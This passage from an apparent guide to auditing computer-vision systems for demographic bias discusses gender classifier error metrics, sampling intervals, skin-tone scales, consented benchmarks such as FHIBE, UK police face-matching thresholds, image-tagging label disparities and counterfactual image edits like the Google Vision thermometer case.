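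The result, 96.5 percent, matches the figure under "TPR". The same calculation for Face++ gives 98.9 percent, which also matches, so the two headings are swapped. The paper's text supports this, because Buolamwini and Gebru interpret a high "true positive rate" for women as meaning that a prediction of "female" is likely to be correct, which is what precision measures. Readers' usual interpretation of the headline error rates is still correct.

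The column headed "FPR", for false positive rate, also needs careful reading. Microsoft's 8.3 percent for women is the share of faces it labeled male that belonged to women, not the share of men it labeled female, which was 2.6 percent.

Precision, the share of faces labeled female that are actually women, can be high even when a classifier misses many women. Face++ labeled only about 451 faces female, although there were 567 women. Those labels were almost always right, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 99 percent precision for a product that missed more than a fifth of women. The re-analysis *Are positive predictive values (PPV) a good criterion?* explains that a system that labels too many faces male will make fewer mistakes when it labels faces female. A companion page, *How well do the softwares do?*, rebuilds the counts for all six skin types and shows that errors rose as skin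 got darker, a pattern that the split into lighter and darker cannot show.

The tendency to label faces male also casts doubt on Face++'s best result, its error rate of 0.7 percent on darker-skinned men. A classifier that labeled every face male would make no errors on men. Roughly a quarter of the darker faces that Face++ labeled male belonged to women, so this tendency probably explains part of its low error rate on darker-skinned men.

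Precision also changes with the mix of people, which is a drawback when comparing groups. If Microsoft's product were tested on 100 women and 900 men, and recognized each group as well as before, it would label about 89 women and 23 men as female. Its precision for women would fall from 96.5 to about 79 percent. Recall, or equivalently the error rate within each true group, is the better basis for comparison. Precision measures how far someone who acts on a label can trust it, so an auditor who knows how people will use the labels should report both.

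### How much a few hundred faces can show

The error rate on 271 faces is an estimate, and another 271 portraits would give a somewhat different figure. If p is the observed error rate and n the number of faces, an approximate 95 percent interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women is 34.7 ± 5.7 percent, or roughly 29 to 40 percent. Face++'s rate is 34.5 percent, a difference of about one portrait, which is too small to rank the two companies. Microsoft's interval for the same group, about 16 to 26 percent, lies entirely below IBM's. All three rates are far above any plausible rate for lighter-skinned men.

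The formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. An auditor can instead ask how high the true error rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of a perfect score. The South African subset includes only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and all three products classified all of them correctly. If the true error rate is r, the chance that one product makes no errors on these faces is (1 − r)²⁷, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 10.5 percent. (Dividing 3 by the number of faces gives a quick estimate, here 11 percent.) The perfect score therefore doesn't rule out an error rate of around one in ten.

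The gap in the South African check is large enough to show despite the small samples. Microsoft's error rate of 23.8 percent on about 154 darker-skinned women has a confidence interval of roughly 17 to 31 percent, still above the range for lighter-skinned women. The sample of 27 lighter-skinned women would have been too small to detect a gap of five percentage points.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They are calculated as if the portraits were a random sample of the faces an auditor cares about, but members of parliament in official portraits are not a random sample of women. Buolamwini and Gebru called their photographs an optimistic sample, since the subjects cooperated and mostly faced the camera in decent light. They expected higher error rates on everyday pictures. No formula can correct for this, so an auditor would need a different set of pictures.

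### Skin tone or race

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted people by skin type instead of race for several reasons. Skin varies a lot among people who share a racial label, so a test set of lighter-skinned Black people would show little about a classifier's errors on darker-skinned Black people. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Skin type matters in photographs too, because camera manufacturers have often tuned default settings to expose lighter skin well.

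The Fitzpatrick scale was poorly suited to the task, as they recognized. Dermatologists use it to judge the risk of skin cancer, and three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white, which leaves few types for most of humanity. The dermatologist also had to work from photographs, without the questionnaire and light-measuring instrument that a proper assessment requires.

Many researchers now prefer the Monk scale, which has ten tones and spreads them more evenly across the human range. But finer categories don't always give better labels. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) reviews experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. An auditor labeling ordinary snapshots may therefore be unable to tell tone 6 from tone 7, so it is still sensible to group neighboring tones, as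 Buolamwini and Gebru did with Fitzpatrick types.

A larger problem is a shortage of pictures. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports that a skin-tone classifier, run over widely used face collections, found none with a substantial number of faces in tones 6 to 10. This was true even of FACET and FairFace, which were built for fairness testing and contain mostly middle tones. The classifier will have made mistakes, but errors of a step or two would hardly account for a shortage across half the scale. An auditor who relies on these collections can say very little about the people *Gender Shades* found to be worst served. *Gender Shades* itself has a gap in the middle of the range because it includes no parliaments from Asia or the Americas.

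Skin tone cannot fully stand in for race or ancestry. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test by Sony AI that found much wider gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them. Dividing people into smaller groups tends to make the best and worst groups more extreme, which may explain some of the difference. But people with the same skin tone can also differ in face shape and hair, and a classifier may respond to those.

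How an audit groups people should depend on the claim it tests. For a claim about cameras and exposure, skin tone is the right measure. For a claim about whether police wrongly suspect Black people more often, self-declared ethnicity is better, because the law and arrest records describe people that way.

### Who decides a person's gender

The three products returned only "male" or "female", and none of the companies explained whether this meant biological sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru called the scheme reductionist but had to use it to score the answers. Their reference labels record how other people perceived each politician. Such labels will nearly always match how politicians with public titles describe themselves. Labels for strangers in web photographs are guesses, though, and whenever a guess is wrong, the auditor marks a correct answer as a mistake.

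Xiang and colleagues asked people for their pronouns instead of guessing. They chose pronouns over gender identity because people usually share their pronouns in public, so publishing them exposes less. They then tested CLIP and BLIP-2, two general models that connect pictures with text. BLIP-2's error rate in predicting pronouns was five times as high for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". CLIP made the fewest errors on people whose hair fit the stereotype for their pronouns, and it often misgendered men with long hair.

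Neither model is recent, so the numbers are weak evidence about current products. But the result about hair fits Buolamwini and Gebru's suspicion that the products they tested were reacting partly to how people present their gender. It also shows how an auditor can investigate such a suspicion without seeing inside the model, by recording hairstyle as well as pronouns.

### Consent and its price

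The members of parliament in *Gender Shades* never agreed to take part. Xiang and colleagues point out that many people who build datasets wrongly assume that a permissive license, which covers the copyright in a photograph, also covers the privacy of the person shown. The intrusion is slight for politicians' official portraits, but more serious when an auditor collects pictures of private individuals from the web, guesses their race and gender, and uploads their faces to a company.

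Much fairness testing has depended on such pictures. Xiang and colleagues compared 27 collections that researchers had used to test for bias. Most were scraped from the web. The creators had withdrawn seven of the collections and mentioned obtaining consent for only four.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is the most thorough attempt so far to do better. It has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Contributors submitted pictures of themselves and reported most of their own details. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, which was typically 12 times the local minimum wage. Sony promises to replace withdrawn pictures where it can. It also used an image generator to paint over bystanders and license plates, and checked the results by hand.

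Few outside auditors could afford to build a benchmark like Sony's. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and kept roughly a third of them. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is around $74 per picture kept, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project over two to three years. The benchmark is public, so other auditors can use it without paying to build their own.

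Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) describes the collection as "demographically balanced", but about 45 percent of the pictures come from Africa and 4 percent from Europe. This imbalance makes up for gaps in older collections. The groups also become tiny when an auditor combines traits. Age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together define 1,234 groups, and the median group has nine pictures. A classifier could make no mistakes on nine pictures and still have a true error rate of 28 percent.

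Comparing so many groups also produces false positives. Fifty groups make 1,225 pairs, and at the usual 5 percent level about 61 of those pairs would show a "significant" difference by chance, even if the classifier's true error rate were the same for every group. Xiang and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out groups of fewer than ten people and applying a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. With this stricter threshold, smaller real differences go undetected. An auditor with a modest budget does better to choose two or three groups in advance and collect plenty of pictures of each.

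### Posed and everyday pictures

Pictures that people submit knowingly are also easier to classify. FHIBE's subjects tend to stand close to the camera and near the middle of the frame, and on many tasks the models Sony tested did better on FHIBE's pictures than on scraped ones. An error rate measured on consenting subjects is therefore likely to be lower than the rate on security camera footage or a crowded photo feed.

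The choice of pictures can change which group appears to get worse results. On FHIBE, systems that detect people in a scene were more accurate for people with darker skin, while on FACET they were more accurate for people with lighter skin. Sony's team could look for a reason because it had recorded pose, how much of each body was visible and many other details. For one of the detectors, the number of visible body parts affected accuracy, and skin tone made no significant difference among pictures that showed most of the body. The difference between the FHIBE and FACET results probably has more to do with people's poses and what was in front of them than with their skin tone.

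One face detector missed people who use "he" more often than people who use "she", and the same records showed that baldness was a major reason. Women whose hair was hidden were usually wearing headwear that left a clear outline of the face. An auditor who had recorded only gender would have found the gap but not known how to close it.

These explanations are limited to the details someone thought to record, and they come from comparing different people, not from an experiment. They are still much more useful than an error rate alone, and an auditor without Sony's budget can record a few likely causes, such as lighting, pose and head covering, for a few hundred pictures.

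### Thresholds in police face searches

Some of the most careful recent measurements concern police systems that search for a face. These systems compare one photograph with every face in a database, rather than choosing from a list of categories. They give each pair a similarity score and return the faces that score above a threshold. The typical mistake is a false match, in which the system returns somebody who merely looks similar. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between groups persisted in the US standards institute's latest round of face-matching tests.

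Face searches are useful here because testers can change the threshold. Microsoft and Face++ gave Buolamwini and Gebru only a final label, so the researchers could not see whether a different threshold would have narrowed the gap in error rates. The UK's National Physical Laboratory could test different thresholds when the Home Office, the interior ministry, asked it to test the software behind the Police National Database. Its subjects were 401 people, mostly from acting agencies, who gave informed consent and stated their own ethnicity and gender. The laboratory mixed their photographs with about 180,000 custody photographs. It reports consent from the 401 subjects, but not from the roughly 116,000 people in the custody photographs.

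National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results at five thresholds. Here the false-match columns show, in percent, how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a face anyway:

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
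| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black subjects had false matches well over a hundred times as often as white subjects. At 0.70, the ratio was about four, although far more people in every group had false matches. The larger ratio is also unreliable, because the white subjects' rate of 0.04 percent probably reflects a single false match. Auditors should therefore report the rates themselves at several thresholds, not only a ratio at one threshold.

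Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches, but the rate of missed matches then differed between groups. The software found the right person for 98 percent of Asian subjects, 91 percent of white subjects and 87 percent of Black subjects. Which difference matters more depends on the use. In a search for a suspect, a false match can put an innocent person under investigation, while a missed match usually means the police have to find the suspect some other way.

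Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police forces successfully lobbied to use a version of the technology known to be biased. The forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

The laboratory also asked who would be falsely matched in practice, and concluded that this can depend more on whom the police search for than on bias in the software. But its figures suggest that false matches would still fall disproportionately on Black women. At a threshold of 0.70, they would account for 37 percent of the top false matches if police searched for all groups equally, and 9 percent if searches followed arrest numbers, although they made up only about 1 percent of the arrests. White men made up 69 percent of the arrests and would account for 29 percent of the false matches if searches followed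 arrest numbers.

The software dates from 2020. Its maker has improved it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. However, police inspectors still found in November 2026 that the search algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports, citing the *Guardian*.

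### When a difference is "not significant"

A finding of no significant bias is weak evidence when it rests on few errors, as the National Physical Laboratory's next test shows. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a system that scans passersby for people on a watchlist. The laboratory ran the software on recordings of the same 401 subjects, who had each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times in 2022.

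At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, three people triggered seven false alerts. The group averages imply that one Black woman triggered five of them. The laboratory rightly says that this is too few to reveal a difference between groups. But under its rules, the system still counts as equitable at that threshold because the difference is not statistically significant, and such a rule makes smaller tests easier to pass.

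Lowering the threshold produced more alerts and made the difference between groups clearer. The difference was already significant at 50, and at 45 there were 48 false alerts, at a rate of 3.5 percent for Black subjects and 0.1 percent for white subjects. The pattern at 55 is in the same direction, and the system most likely has the same tendency there but makes too few errors for a test of this size to measure it. The low error rate does benefit the public. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people who pass. For Black women the same calculation gives about one in 1,200, which only just meets the one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests, and that estimate depends on a single person.

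Ten walks by that woman are not ten independent tests, because whatever made her resemble someone on the watchlist was there every time. The laboratory accounted for this by calculating a rate for each subject and then averaging across subjects. An auditor who submits five photographs each of 60 people should likewise treat the sample size as 60, not 300, or the confidence interval will be too narrow.

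Essex Police had the Corsight system tested twice, once by Cambridge researchers and once by the laboratory. Both studies found that it recognized Black men on the watchlist more reliably than any other group, but only the Cambridge study found the difference statistically significant (Essex Police, 2026). The force paused its use of the cameras after the Cambridge result, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

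The two studies disagree less than they seem to. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory's recognition rates were 94 percent for Black men and 86 percent for white men. That gap is about three standard errors, which would usually count as significant if only those two groups were compared. The laboratory tested all six combinations of ethnicity and gender together, which made the test less sensitive to this gap.

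The day of filming may also explain part of the gap. More of the Black subjects took part on July 28, at Piccadilly Circus, than on any other date. The system recognized 93 percent of everyone on the watchlist that day, compared with 84 percent on Oxford Street three weeks earlier. Buolamwini and Gebru could separate the effect of skin tone from that of photographic conditions by looking only at the images from South Africa. The equivalent here would be to compare Black and white men who walked past the same camera on the same day.

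## Testing which labels a system gives to whom

To count a classifier's errors, an auditor needs a right label for each picture, but many pictures have dozens of right labels. A senator's portrait, for example, can correctly be labeled "official", "hair" or "suit". A classifier that uses "official" more often for men and "hair" more often for women treats the two groups differently, even if every label is correct.

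The problem is most obvious with image-tagging services, commercial classifiers that return several words for each picture, usually from a list the company does not publish. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) explains that the choice of words matters because tags influence what, and whom, people consider important in a picture.

### From raw tags to a comparison

An auditor collects the labels, groups them into themes, compares how often each group of people receives each theme, and corrects for the number of comparisons. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues did this in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (2019) with services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM, Imagga and Microsoft. They submitted 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, showing 307 women and 290 men in the same gray T-shirt and a neutral pose. Clothing and background were the same in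 every picture, so they could not explain differences in the labels.

Amazon's service used 32 different tags on these portraits, and Clarifai's used 95. Three researchers sorted the tags independently, then met until they agreed on 16 themes, including hair, clothing, attractiveness, character traits and occupation. Grouping tags into themes lets an auditor compare services with different vocabularies. It also reduces false alarms, because the auditor runs 96 tests (16 themes on six services) instead of one for each of the 375 tags in the six vocabularies.

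Grouping tags into themes also introduces the auditor's own opinions. "Girl" conveys both gender and age, and the published list gives "smiling" as an example of both an action and an emotion. Settling the themes before looking at who received which tags is safer, because an auditor who has already noticed a difference may be tempted to define a theme to fit it.

Clarifai assigned tags about looks to 72 percent of the portraits and Imagga to 98 percent. In both systems, these tags made up a larger share of the tags for women than of those for men. For Clarifai, gender accounted for 44 percent of the variation in that share. Clarifai used "cute", "pretty", "sexy" and "attractive" only for women, and it gave the tag "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men.

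Imagga's 98 percent also shows why it helps to compare services as well as groups. If a service applied judgmental labels about looks equally often to every group, comparing the groups would show no gap, but many people would still object to the service.

Kyriakou and colleagues compared racial groups with Tukey's test, which corrects for multiple comparisons by keeping the chance of even one false alarm among the six pairs of groups at 5 percent. Clarifai labelled the looks of Black people less often than those of any other group, and these differences were significant under this test. But the correction covers only the pairs within one theme and one service. When they checked whether race affected how often the six services got a person's gender right, they made 18 comparisons and found four significant differences, compared with about one expected by chance.

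### A gap hidden in the coefficients

The starkest result in this audit gets only a sentence or two. IBM's service assigned an occupation or social role, such as "actor", "orator" or "social scientist", to about a third of the portraits. Kyriakou and colleagues note that Black men received few of these tags compared with Asian women, who were the reference group in their regression. The published coefficients are enough to work out the rate for every group. For Black men they add up to −3.401, which gives:

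1 ÷ (1 + e^3.401) ≈ 0.032

That is 3 of the 93 Black men. The same calculation for the other groups gives whole numbers of people too, so the table below should be exact:

| Group | Portraits | Given an occupation tag | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| Asian men | 52 | 16 | 31 |
| Latino men | 52 | 22 | 42 |
| White men | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Asian women | 57 | 17 | 30 |
| White women | 90 | 28 | 31 |
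| Latina women | 56 | 24 | 43 |
| Black women | 104 | 49 | 47 |

When people are grouped by race alone, 26 percent of Black people and 39 percent of white people received these tags. Those figures hide the difference between Black women, who received the tags as often as white men did, and Black men, who hardly ever received them. The gap between Black and white men is far too wide to be due to chance.

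It is harder to say which group the service treated worse. A gray T-shirt gives no clue to anyone's job, so leaving job tags off the Black men's photos avoided a baseless guess. But someone who used the tags to search a photo library for scientists or officials would hardly ever find a Black man.

### Correct labels, chosen unequally

In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) avoided that difficulty by choosing people who all had the same job. They submitted official portraits of members of the US Congress to Google Cloud Vision. They then sorted the labels into five categories and estimated how many labels in each category a typical woman and a typical man received, holding age, race and party constant. The estimates for labels about bodies and physical traits were 5.3 for women and 1.8 for men. For occupations, they were 3 for women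 and 4.7 for men. The only occupation that Google gave to women more often than to men was "television presenter".

They also checked whether the service's labels were generally right. Paid workers looked at 9,250 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, each with five possible labels, some from Google and some picked at random from other pictures. The workers mostly chose Google's labels and rejected the random ones, so the service would have done well on an ordinary accuracy test. They also agreed more often with labels with higher confidence scores, so the score was a useful guide here, although the check left out labels scored below 0.75.

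A difference in label rates still needs care, because the people in the pictures may really differ. No congressman in the set had long hair and no congresswoman wore a necktie, so nobody should be surprised that those labels split by gender. Schwemmer and colleagues therefore compare only people who share the feature in question. For a label such as "hairstyle", the quantity to check is:

d = P(label | hair visible, woman) − P(label | hair visible, man)

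If d is zero, the service assigns hair labels to women and men equally often. To check whether baldness could explain the gap, they counted by hand how many people had visible hair. About 2 percent of the women had none showing, because of hats, while 3 percent of the men were completely bald and another 7 percent partly bald. Even if the partly bald men are counted as having no hair, women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. Yet Google applied the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and very few of the men.

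The same check on smiling found an even wider gap. Google labeled more than 90 percent of the women as smiling and less than 25 percent of the men, but one of the researchers counted smiles on 91 percent of the women and 86 percent of the men. Schwemmer and colleagues nevertheless advise others to avoid the label, since people disagree about what counts as a smile. That is good advice for small gaps but seems too cautious for this one, because disagreement could explain it only if about 60 percent of the men were borderline cases.

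Amazon's and Microsoft's services showed similar patterns and made more outright mistakes. Amazon labeled some congresswomen "kid" or "teen", although the youngest member was 34, and Microsoft found cakes and kitchens in women's portraits that contained neither.

Unequal labeling can also mislead researchers who use the labels. About 5 percent of the pictures tweeted by congresswomen received the label "girl", compared with 1.5 percent of those tweeted by congressmen. Many of these "girls" may have been the congresswomen themselves, so a political scientist who took the labels literally might wrongly conclude that the women posted more pictures of children.

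### Google's search by image

Uniform portraits make comparisons clean but show little about how a system handles ordinary photographs. In *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021) used ordinary photographs for a large-scale test of Google's search by image, which took a picture and returned a short description along with links and similar pictures. They submitted 24,100 photographs from UTKFace, a collection gathered from the web, once in full and once cropped to the face. The figure of more than 40,000 faces in their abstract therefore counts each photograph twice. An automated browser uploaded the 48,200 files and saved 17,944 different labels, such as "old lady on beach" and "happy african with laptop".

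With so many labels, they measured variety as well as content. If p is the share of a group's pictures that received a particular label, the group's entropy is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all the labels. It is zero if everyone receives the same label and rises as the labels become more varied. White men scored highest, at 5.9, and women in the "other" racial category lowest, at 4.7. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya take this as evidence that Google described white men more richly. But the groups in UTKFace differ in size, and when thousands of labels are possible, a group with more photographs tends to collect more of the rare ones, which raises its score. An auditor should compare equally large samples from each group.

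They then used a regression to test how age, gender and race affected the chance of receiving each of 39 adjectives, with white men as the baseline. Women were more likely than men to get "beautiful", "hot" and "sexy" and less likely to get "smart". Black people were more likely than white people to get "bad", "sad" and "ugly". Six effects on 39 adjectives make 234 tests, so about 12 would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The paper reports more than 50 such effects, so most are probably real, but a single surprising one, such as Asian people receiving "nice" more often, is weak evidence.

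Differences between the photographs are a bigger concern than chance. People in web pictures choose their clothes, poses and settings, and some of these choices differ by group. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya themselves attribute the label "sitting" on Asian women and the high share of "elders" among white people to the image collection. The label "hot" could also result from the photographs, and ruling this out would require checking how the women were posing.

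Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya explain the labels using the work of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that people reproduce the culture that formed them. Under this theory, the designers and owners of Google's system are responsible for its white male view of the world. The labels are consistent with the theory, but the audit did not examine the designers or the training data. Some labels, such as "best african beautiful girls", look like search queries. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya accept that this is possible but reply that Google is still responsible for what it shows, which is a fair point whether or not Bourdieu was right.

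They also tested nine women and nine men from the top of the technology industry. Google recognized these executives by name in published photographs, so the test used ten video stills of each person instead. The women were labeled "girl" or "blond" 81 percent of the time, while the men's most common label was "gentleman", at 30 percent. Jeff Bezos was labeled a nerd, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, a police officer. The 180 stills were not uniform and came from a sample of only 18 people. But the executives' similar rank makes it hard to attribute the difference between women and men to their jobs.

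### Models that write descriptions

The services in these audits are several years old, and newer general models can describe a photograph in sentences. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that accept text, images, audio and video. Differences between demographic groups were generally smaller on image and video tasks than on audio tasks, where the models did much worse and often gave only a few narrow answers. The image results are encouraging, but Elobaid measured accuracy on tasks such as estimating demographic traits and recognizing activities. A model could identify every woman correctly and still describe women by their looks and men by their work.

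One reason to test which labels a system gives to whom is that training pictures show some groups of people more often than others. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that in one large public collection, about 42 percent of the boxes drawn around people show men and 35 percent show women.

The procedure for tagging services also applies here, with a few changes. The auditor gives the model the same instruction with every portrait, repeats each request several times because the wording of the descriptions varies between runs, and sorts the words into themes. The auditor has to choose the instruction carefully. "Describe this person" lets the audit test what the model mentions unprompted, whereas "What does this person do for a living?" forces a guess. Counting refusals is also useful, since a model might refuse to describe people from some groups more often than others.

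### The thermometer and the gun

All of these audits compare different people. An auditor can also submit a photograph, change one thing in it and submit it again. In the best-known example, from April 2020, the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch gave Google's Vision service a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a handheld infrared thermometer, a device shaped a little like a pistol. The service returned the label "gun". With a light overlay on the skin, the label changed to "tool", according to Kayser-Bril in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*. A separate photograph of a light-skinned person with a similar device was labelled "electronic device".

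The edited picture is much better evidence than the separate photograph, which could differ in any number of ways. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) explain that a feature can occur with a label without causing it, because both may depend on something else in the picture. To find a cause, one has to know what the output would have been if the feature had been different. The overlay showed this for one picture, on one version of the service, on April 3, 2020.

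Google apologized and changed the service within days. *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) quotes Tracy Frey, a director at the company, who called the result "unacceptable" and acknowledged its connection with racism. She also wrote that Google had found objects mislabeled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Google had adjusted the confidence scores to label firearms more accurately.

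A classifier can make mistakes across a range of skin tones and still make more of them on dark skin. The quoted statement gives no error rates, so it does not rule this out. AlgorithmWatch had no error rates either, so it could not show that Google was wrong.

Restricting when a label appears makes later audits harder to interpret. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that Google now displays "gun" only when the software's confidence is very high. This could hide a difference between groups without removing it. In 2015, after its Photos app labeled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend "gorillas", Google blocked that label altogether. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) found the block still in effect. An auditor who counted that label on photographs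 of people would find none and might conclude that Google had repaired the classifier. Submitting a few photographs of gorillas would reveal the block.

### From one edit to a rate

One edited picture cannot show how often skin tone changes a label. The thermometer may have been a borderline case, where a slightly brighter background would also have changed the label. Lightening the skin in other pictures might add the label "gun" as often as it removed it. Even if skin tone had no effect and labels flipped at random, a single flip would remove "gun" half the time.

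A set of matched edits deals with this. Suppose an auditor collects 200 photographs of hands holding harmless objects, makes a darker and a lighter version of each, and submits all 400. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer show no difference. Let b be the number of pairs where only the darker hand gets "gun", c the number where only the lighter hand does, and n the number of pairs. The difference between the two rates is:

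(b − c) ÷ n

If b is 14 and c is 4, the darker versions get "gun" 5 percentage points more often, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. If skin tone made no difference, the 18 flips should split about evenly, and a split at least this lopsided would happen only about 3 percent of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test. HUD's housing researchers used similar reasoning when they compared the number of visits that favored white testers with the number that favored Black testers.

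The result applies to photographs like the 200 in the set, so the auditor should choose them before seeing any labels. The photographs should also vary, because 200 pictures of the same hand and thermometer would be little more useful than one.

An apparent difference between groups can come from a single example. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a text-only audit in which language models assessed patients whose race and sex were either stated or implied by a name. In four open-weight models, no difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name. The study recommends using several names for each group and reporting a noise floor, meaning how much the answers change when nothing relevant has changed. An auditor of image classifiers could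 measure this floor by submitting pairs of pictures that differ only in a slight crop. If the label "gun" appears or disappears in 8 percent of those pairs, a similar rate after a change in skin tone is little evidence that skin tone affects the label, unless the changes are mostly in one direction.

### What else the edit changes

A light overlay on a hand changes the skin tone, but it also alters the contrast with the background, flattens shadows and may leave an unnatural edge. The classifier might respond to any of these changes. Replacing the hand with another person's avoids the artificial look but changes the grip, the angle and perhaps the sleeve. An image generator can make a more natural edit, but it may also subtly redraw the fingers or the thermometer.

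Lighting adds to the difficulty, because skin can look brighter in a photograph when the person has lighter skin or when the light is stronger. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes 150 photographs of one African American person. Because the photographs were overexposed, an automated tool rated the person's skin mostly as types I to III on the Fitzpatrick scale, the lighter half. After color correction, most ratings fell between III and V. A classifier might therefore treat a lightened hand like a dark hand under bright light.

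Extra versions of each picture help to separate these explanations. The auditor can brighten the background and leave the skin alone, or tint the hand blue. If "gun" disappears every time, the label was fragile and skin tone had little to do with it. The auditor can also darken the skin, since an overlay that merely confuses the classifier is unlikely to produce the same offensive label repeatedly. AlgorithmWatch did this with cartoon characters, and Kayser-Bril reports that in most cases a dark overlay on the skin was enough for Google to label a character an animal instead of a human. He gives no count, and the images were cartoons rather than photographs, but the repetition makes this better evidence than the thermometer test. In one of the cartoon tests, Google returned the label "Mammals", which is true of all humans, only for the darker characters.

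Auditors can also keep the person the same and change the background. In *To “See” is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) put portraits on backgrounds associated with one gender or the other. If the tags for a woman change when a kitchen replaces an office, the setting is influencing how the service describes her, and an auditor comparing ordinary photographs of women and men would mistake part of that influence for an effect of gender.

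When editing is impractical, Sani and colleagues suggest having people annotate each picture with features that might matter, such as lighting, clothing and pose. A program then checks which features remain linked to the label when others are held constant, and marks those whose link could still be due to a hidden common cause. Sani and colleagues tried the method on bird photographs and chest X-rays. It depends on people annotating the right features, and the researchers acknowledge that direct intervention may be more informative where it is possible.

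Even a perfect edit of skin tone would test only skin tone, not race. If an auditor also changed the hair, facial features, clothing and setting, the picture would show a different person. For a claim about race, it makes sense to use both edits to test particular visual cues and uniform portraits of many real people to measure their combined effect.

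## Examining training images and lists of categories

Testing a classifier's answers can show that it calls women "girl" and men "gentleman", but not where it learned to do so. The explanation may lie in the training pictures, but vendors seldom publish theirs, so outside auditors mostly study public datasets. They look at a sample of pictures, read the category list and find out who attached the labels and what instructions they were given. Some then train a classifier on the dataset to see what it learns from the labels.

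ImageNet is a good case to learn from because its creators documented how they built it and later audited it themselves. Researchers use a thousand of its categories as a benchmark, but the full collection has about 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which are kinds of people.

### Pictures, categories and instructions

A random sample of pictures is a poor way to find bad categories. ImageNet has 2,832 categories for people, which hold about 8 percent of its pictures. A random sample of 300 pictures would include about 25 from these categories, so it would miss nearly all of them. A better method is to read the whole list, which takes a few hours, and then draw a fixed number of pictures from each category that looks doubtful.

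ImageNet's list of categories came from WordNet, a database in which psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been grouping English words by meaning since 1985. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), whose team includes two of ImageNet's original builders, describes how the list was adapted. In 2009 the builders dropped every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but some offensive words got through.

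For each remaining category, a program collected candidate pictures from search engines, whose results were only about 10 percent accurate. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the category's name and definition with a batch of candidates and clicked every picture that fit. More than 50,000 workers took part.

These instructions matter when assigning blame for the bias. *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019), a report in *The Art Newspaper*, attributes it to the prejudices of low-paid workers, but the workers didn't choose the categories. A worker asked to pick out the snobs in a batch of photographs can reject every photograph, but can't object to the use of "snob" as a category.

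The procedure could distort even an inoffensive category. Most pictures under "Bahamian" show people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines returned the most distinctive pictures, and workers agreed only on those, which skewed the category without anyone intending it.

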